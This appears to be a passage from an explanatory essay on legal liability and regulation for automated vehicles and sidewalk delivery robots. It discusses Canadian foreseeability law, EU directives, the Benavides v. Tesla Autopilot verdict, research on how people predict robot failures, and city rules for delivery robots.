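The committee also had to deal with foreseeability, which Canadian courts can interpret narrowly. In one leading case, a garage owner left a car unlocked with the keys in the ashtray, and a teenager stole it and drove recklessly. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the owner could not reasonably have foreseen the risk of injury. By that standard, hardly any emergent behaviour would be foreseeable, and people hurt by machines would have less protection than people hurt by humans.

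The committee proposed treating unpredictability itself as a known risk. A company that releases a system knowing it may behave unexpectedly could not defend itself by saying it never expected a particular accident. To limit liability, the court would consider what people knew about the system at the time, its intended use, and other uses or misuses that the company knew of or could have predicted.

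This answers Calo fairly directly, but it makes foreseeability much less important in deciding cases. Almost any developer of a system that learns from data knows it may do something surprising, so most cases would depend on whether the developer took reasonable care.

### What happened to the proposals

The committee designed its recommendations so that judges could adopt them without waiting for legislation. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability Project* page lists the work as completed and mentions no court or legislature adopting them, though one may have.

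The committee had also studied two European Commission proposals. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept liability based on fault but let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. The other, the new Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, and lets courts presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

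The EU has dropped the proposal that most resembled British Columbia's and kept the stricter one. Victims in Europe must still show that the product was defective, or persuade a court to presume it was, which is more than Vladeck would require.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla hit a truck crossing the road. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to keep watching. Smart and colleagues use the crash to illustrate all four kinds of failure. The sensors mistook the truck for a cloud, and the software did not fully implement the instruction to detect anything the car might hit. A test with back-lit white objects might have revealed the problem, and the driver could have been warned that the sensors work poorly when the sun is in certain positions. Smart and colleagues also blame Brown in part, saying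 he was watching a movie.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Later that year the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the truck driver had failed to give way and that Brown had relied too much on the automation. It also concluded that Tesla's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods.

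The Board also found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. The crash therefore looks more like the result of a limit Tesla could have known about in advance than a strange mistake about a cloud. On the education theory, the main questions would then be how clearly Tesla explained the limit and, if drivers were likely to ignore the explanation, why the car let them ignore it.

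### The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury considered similar questions in August 2025. George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). He hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians but neither alerted McGee nor braked, according to Quimbee's study guide to the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

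The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Singleton Schreiber, a law firm that represented the victims, puts the full compensation at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims.

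The victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School points out that if a driver had sued instead and the jury had divided the blame the same way, the driver would have received nothing in most states.

Smart and colleagues published their article four years before the verdict, so applying their theory to it goes beyond what they wrote. The jury also did not use their categories. The plaintiffs brought their design claim under strict product liability, alongside a claim for failure to warn (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025).

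With those cautions, the theory fits the case quite well. The sensors seem to have worked, so this was not mainly a syntactic failure. The victims could not have received a useful warning, so the next question is whether the system should have been designed differently. The plaintiffs named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot in that area, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The first two are the kind of safeguard that Smart and colleagues call for when a warning isn't enough.

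The case also shows that a duty to inform may do little for a bystander. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a defence law firm's account, explains that the judge dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation before trial because Tesla owed these plaintiffs no direct duty of that kind. The education theory also doesn't explain why Tesla's share should be 33% rather than 10% or 60%. A jury can use it to decide which omissions to look for, but not how much weight to give each one against the fault of a driver who was looking for his phone.

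Tesla's supporters think its share should be zero. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other trade groups argue that the plaintiffs identified no car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the safety features. Braking for hazards outside the lane could also make cars stop for things that aren't there. The brief also calls it "nonsensical" to require warnings about obvious risks. That is a fair point about looking for a phone while driving, but it is less convincing about Autopilot, since a driver may not realise that the system can detect a stop sign and still do nothing.

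Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) case page.

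## Whether people can learn a robot's limits and whether robots can obey the rules

Grimm and her co-authors want companies to explain what their robots can't do. This protects people only if they understand the explanation and remember it when they need it. Pedestrians usually get no explanation, so they depend on rules for how robots behave in public. Robots have to be able to follow those rules.

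### Why comparisons with people mislead

People are fairly good at predicting each other. Smart and colleagues describe a driver who slows down and flashes her lights at someone waiting to turn onto a busy street. The person waiting can guess that she is letting them in. People tend to predict machines the same way, but this works badly. After adaptive cruise control has braked for hundreds of cars, a driver may feel that it "knows" when to slow down, though the system only compares a distance reading with a preset gap.

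In the project slides *Crafting Quality Law and Policy for Robotics*, Grimm, Smart and colleagues partly blame roboticists, who compare their machines to people to help a lay audience or to sell a product. The group worries about laws that give an AI system the same status as a person and so relieve the company of responsibility. They also suggest different wording, such as writing that a robot "detects" someone rather than "sees" them. The suggestion is plausible, but the slides list it as a hypothesis, and the group's two experiments from 2023 did not compare the wordings.

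A robot's looks and manners can also affect what people believe about it. In *To Smile or Not to Smile?*, Schneider, Billah and Fitter showed 100 people online a photograph and three short videos of one of two delivery robots, either the box-shaped Starship or Dax, which has a head that nods and eyes that can turn into hearts. People rated Dax as warmer and more competent, but they worried more about it storing data because they could see the camera in its head. Starship robots also have cameras, and people can't tell from a nod how well a robot detects a kerb.

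### Automation levels and the handoff

The word "autonomous" has a similar drawback, because it suggests a machine that can look after itself. The car industry tries to be more exact. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5:

- At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, as with adaptive cruise control.
- At Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout.
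- At Level 3 the driver may look away in certain conditions, but must take over when the car signals.
- At Level 4 the car needs no human backup within its set conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

A driver can learn from a car's automation level who is supposed to be watching the road, but not what the sensors miss. Two Level 2 cars may fail in quite different situations.

Levels 2 and 3 also depend on a handoff, in which a relaxed driver must suddenly take control. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 145 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up, understand the problem and act. Better automation may make this worse, since a driver who has had no trouble for months has less reason to keep watching.

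More information doesn't solve this, because a driver can know that they should be ready to take over and still not be ready, as was presumably true of the Tesla driver looking for his phone. So where a warning can't work, Smart and colleagues want a safer design. Warnings are more promising for limits that a user can plan around, such as when an automated car's makers have tested it only on paved roads.

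### Two experiments on predicting failure

Grimm's group has tested whether people can predict a machine's failures without learning the engineering. In *Towards Improving User Expectations of Robots* (2023), Balali, Afflerbach and colleagues began with technology that people already use. They surveyed 68 people online about four kinds of phone app: face filters, face unlock, camera translation and check deposit. For one or two apps they had used, participants looked at sets of five pictures, chose the ones on which the app might fail, then picked a reason and a fix, such as turning on a light.

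Average scores ranged from 0.83 for translation to 0.88 for filters, out of a possible 1. These scores are good, but someone who never predicted a failure would presumably have scored 0.6, because only two pictures in each set showed a failure and leaving a good picture alone earned full marks.

Participants also largely disagreed with the statement that the apps don't "know" a face is there and just look for anything face-like. The researchers take this as a sign that people credit software with human knowledge. But participants may partly have been using "know" loosely, since they predicted failures well.

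People mostly did not connect the apps with robots, which is the more awkward result for Grimm's purposes. A hotel robot that reads signs to find a room uses much the same technology as a translation app, but few participants thought so. They made a fairly strong association only between face unlock and a hospital robot that identifies patients.

Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues, in *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems* (2023), taught people about robots directly. The navigation lesson used a table-top model of a hospital and a small 3D-printed robot. A tablet displayed simulated laser beams over the model and plotted the distances as a bar graph. The experimenter put the robot in two places that produced the same graph, so participants could see why it might be unable to determine its location. The experimenter then moved it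 towards a glass door and a table with thin legs to show how a laser can miss them.

In a separate lesson on object detection, participants moved a camera, a flashlight and some clutter around a wet floor sign until the software stopped detecting it. Other people took each lesson through a website with videos. Before and after the lesson, everyone answered questions about which scenes would cause a failure, why, and how to fix it.

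The navigation lesson improved people's answers, and it worked better in person than on the website. People already did well on object detection before that lesson, so they had less room to improve. Their scores fell in the website version, which the researchers thought might be partly due to boredom.

The researchers conclude that physically causing a failure teaches more than watching one. The evidence is a bit muddled because participants found it hard to move the robot while holding the tablet, so the experimenter moved it for them in the navigation lesson. They also acknowledge that having an experimenter in the room may have made people pay more attention.

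A third study, a 2024 paper by Ayan Robinson, Grimm and Naomi Fitter, used videos about delivery robots to "calibrate people on how well robots can move", according to Grimm's publication list, *Sitemap*, which gives no results. Companies' own videos may make people's judgments less accurate. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people judge a robot's abilities more accurately if the video discloses that it contains computer-generated images or that a human is operating the robot.

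### From a lesson to a warning

The in-person sessions took about 40 minutes, roughly half of it spent on surveys. Participants answered the final questions right afterwards, with pictures of possible failures in front of them. Robot owners get no such prompt. The experiments did not measure whether they could notice, perhaps months later and while thinking about something else, that a door is made of glass.

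The group was mainly trying to reach lawyers and policymakers, who have time to think. In 2022 it took the demonstrations to We Robot and to a conference for science writers, and more than 100 people have tried them. A two-question survey suggested that people could identify failures after a few minutes, but the researchers say the setting made it hard to collect robust data. They planned to study next whether the demonstrations change people's opinions of proposed laws.

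In these experiments, people with no training could often pick out a failure when they saw a concrete scene. This suggests that a picture of the robot heading for a glass door may be a better warning than a sentence saying that sensors may not detect all obstacles, although the experiments did not compare different kinds of warnings. Smart and colleagues also prefer specific warnings, because a broad disclaimer doesn't guide users and leaves them to accept a lot of risk. But a company can only write a specific warning if it has done the testing.

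### Working towards a rule that a robot can keep

A pedestrian can't study a robot's limits before meeting it, so Grimm and Thomasen look at the rules instead. They start with the ideal regulation, written without regard to engineering, and the most elegant robot, designed without regard to regulation. They then revise both until they reach the strongest set of rules that still allows a viable product. Sometimes a gap remains between the least that regulators could realistically accept and what a robot can do by itself. Grimm and Thomasen want to expose these gaps so that lawyers and engineers can work on them.

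The project's own case is the sidewalk delivery robot. According to the project slides, existing laws focused mainly on the robot's size and weight, rather than on safety, privacy or liability. That is understandable, since an inspector can check size and weight with a tape measure and a scale, but compliance with a rule about behaviour is harder to check.

Yielding to pedestrians is a good example, although the details and numbers here are illustrative and don't come from Grimm and Thomasen. Suppose the ideal rule is that a robot must always yield, and the simplest robot is a box on wheels that brakes when a sensor detects something within a metre.

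If the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second, takes half a second to react and then brakes steadily for one second, it needs 1.5 metres to stop. In that time, someone walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second covers 2.1 metres. The robot must therefore detect them from at least 3.6 metres away to avoid contact, which is beyond the range of the one-metre sensor. At half the speed, with the same brakes and reaction time, about 2 metres is enough. The company can buy a longer-range sensor, or the regulator can lower the speed limit.

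A robot can also stop without yielding. On a sidewalk five feet wide, a two-foot robot that stops in the middle leaves 18 inches on each side, which is too narrow for a wheelchair. If it stops at the edge, it leaves 36 inches, which is the minimum for an accessible route under general federal standards but less than the 48 inches in newer sidewalk guidelines. So the regulator might rewrite the rule to require the robot to pull over and leave 48 inches clear. The robot would then have to stay off sidewalks narrower than six feet, which the company could ensure with a map instead of another sensor.

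Suppose a rule requires a better sensor that costs $3,000 and lasts three years on a robot that makes ten deliveries a day. The sensor adds about 27 cents to each delivery, which the company can probably bear. If the rule instead required a human escort at $20 an hour, and the robot made two deliveries an hour, the escort would add $10 to each delivery and probably end the business.

**Enforcement.** An inspector needs a way to measure yielding without waiting for an injury. *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* applies one such measure, "post-encroachment time", to video from the Northern Arizona University campus. This is the interval between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there. A regulator could set a minimum interval and check it on video.

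No sensor is perfect, so the robot will either stop too often or sometimes fail to yield. Grimm and Thomasen ask which of these happens, and how sure anyone can be that a violation came from faulty technology and not from a deliberate choice by the designer. If the robot's records show that it detected a person and kept going, the cause is the software's instructions or the designer's priorities. If they show no detection, the sensor may have failed, or the designer may have set a high detection threshold so that the robot would stop less and deliver faster. Since one incident isn't enough to tell which, an investigator could compare many, because a broken sensor would affect one robot while a threshold would affect the whole fleet. The investigator could also ask who chose the setting and what tests they had seen. Even then, a violation can have both causes, as when a designer buys a cheap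 sensor that misses people in dim light.

The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) says it is inadequate for robots always to give way, because some are automated wheelchairs with a passenger and others carry emergency medical supplies. The wheelchair seems the easier exception, because its passenger is effectively a pedestrian. The medical exception is harder because other people on the sidewalk can't tell which robots are carrying emergency supplies.

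### What people on one campus reported

Oregon State University has had Starship robots for several years, so people there know them from daily life. Schneider and colleagues, including Grimm, studied 214 Reddit posts about the robots and interviewed 29 people for the group's most detailed 2024 study of the subject.

The posts were more negative than positive. A quarter of them concerned hazards, including robots that blocked traffic or cut in front of cyclists, and one that hit a blind pedestrian and damaged their mobility aid. Counts of posts can mislead, however, because about a third of the hazard posts came from an argument among five people over whether the headlights were harmful, and one of the five wrote ten of those posts.

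People were much friendlier in the interviews, where 78% of general comments were positive. The researchers suspect that internet culture made the posts harsher and that interviewees may have wanted to please the interviewer. Four of the 29 had seen a collision, mostly a light brush against a pedestrian, and many more had seen robots get stuck.

Two findings suggest that people may have trouble protecting their own interests. Most interviewees did not think the robots stored sensor data, although Starship's privacy policy allows the company to keep video for up to 60 days. When the researchers described an inattentive pedestrian tripping over a robot, 59% blamed the pedestrian and only 7% blamed the robot alone. People who blame themselves are unlikely to complain, so a regulator that relies on complaints may hear about too few accidents.

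Disabled people stand to gain and lose the most. One post mentioned that delivery helps during flare-ups of post-traumatic stress disorder, while another described robots blocking curb cuts, the ramps between sidewalk and street. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a project with people who have mobility disabilities, notes that delivery robots face sidewalk challenges similar to theirs and may become obstacles themselves. A wheeled robot needs curb cuts for the same reason a wheelchair does, so a rule that only told it to stop for people could leave it blocking the curb cut a wheelchair user needs.

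### Sidewalk rules in 2026

American rules for sidewalk robots still vary from state to state. Schneider and colleagues report that 21 states had passed laws on delivery robots by May 2023. Some of these laws were generous to the companies. Kingson (2021) reported in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* that Pennsylvania had classified the robots as pedestrians. That law compares robots to people, which is an odd starting point for deciding who should give way to whom.

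Cities have since taken different approaches. Moe and Andrews (2026) report in *Make Room for Robots* that Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes. Los Angeles allows them under detailed rules, including speed limits, weight caps and data sharing. A draft international standard, ISO 4448, covers how sidewalk robots should behave, including standing aside and keeping a "shy distance" from people. It has no direct legal force in the United States, but cities could write parts of it into their permits.

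According to Moe and Andrews, current right-of-way law assumes that everyone is human or under human control, and has no rule for how a robot should yield or show that it is yielding. In practice, people may yield instead. One Chicago pedestrian who met a delivery robot with its headlights on said, "we instinctively got out of its way."

Rules can also fail to cover what a robot should do after something goes wrong. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center describes a collision in Jersey City that injured a cyclist, after which the delivery robot appeared to leave the scene until a bystander stopped it. A human driver knows to stay, but perhaps nobody had given the robot that instruction.

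A robot can also cause trouble while obeying the rules. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis treated them as four-way stops, as the rules required. But the cars also sent remote staff too many requests to confirm what to do. Moe and Andrews count nearly 1,600 stoppages, and someone had to retrieve 64 of the cars. Testing one car against the rule would not have revealed this problem, so Grimm and Thomasen's method would have to consider the fleet as well as the robot.

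### The case for restricting robots first

Some people would rather keep robots off the sidewalk until companies show that the robots belong there. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robots, and over a quarter of them had also filed incident reports, some describing injuries or blocked wheelchairs. In February, an alderman had said he would block expansion in one of the pilot neighbourhoods.

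Their case is strong. Pedestrians did not agree to take part, and most of them gain nothing from the deliveries. Any robot can comply with a ban, and any officer can enforce it, because there are no thresholds to dispute. If regulators instead revise the rules until the product is viable, they could end up weakening pedestrians' protection to suit a company's budget. Thomasen herself argued in a 2020 article, which Schneider and colleagues cite, that people should have priority over delivery robots in public spaces.

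But a ban takes away deliveries that some disabled people value, and it prevents a city from learning how the robots behave on its own streets. Moe and Andrews think local officials can achieve more with permits that require incident reports, accessibility audits and disclosure of how many remote staff are on duty.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Grimm and Thomasen's method can end with a gap, and a city could reasonably refuse a permit until the company closes it. Restriction seems most justified on narrow or crowded sidewalks, where a robot may be unable to yield however good its sensors are. On wide sidewalks, the case for it depends more on how often the robots cause trouble. Petitions and Reddit posts can't establish that, because they include incidents but not the encounters that went smoothly. The companies are best placed to supply those figures, which is a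 good reason to require their release as a condition of any trial.
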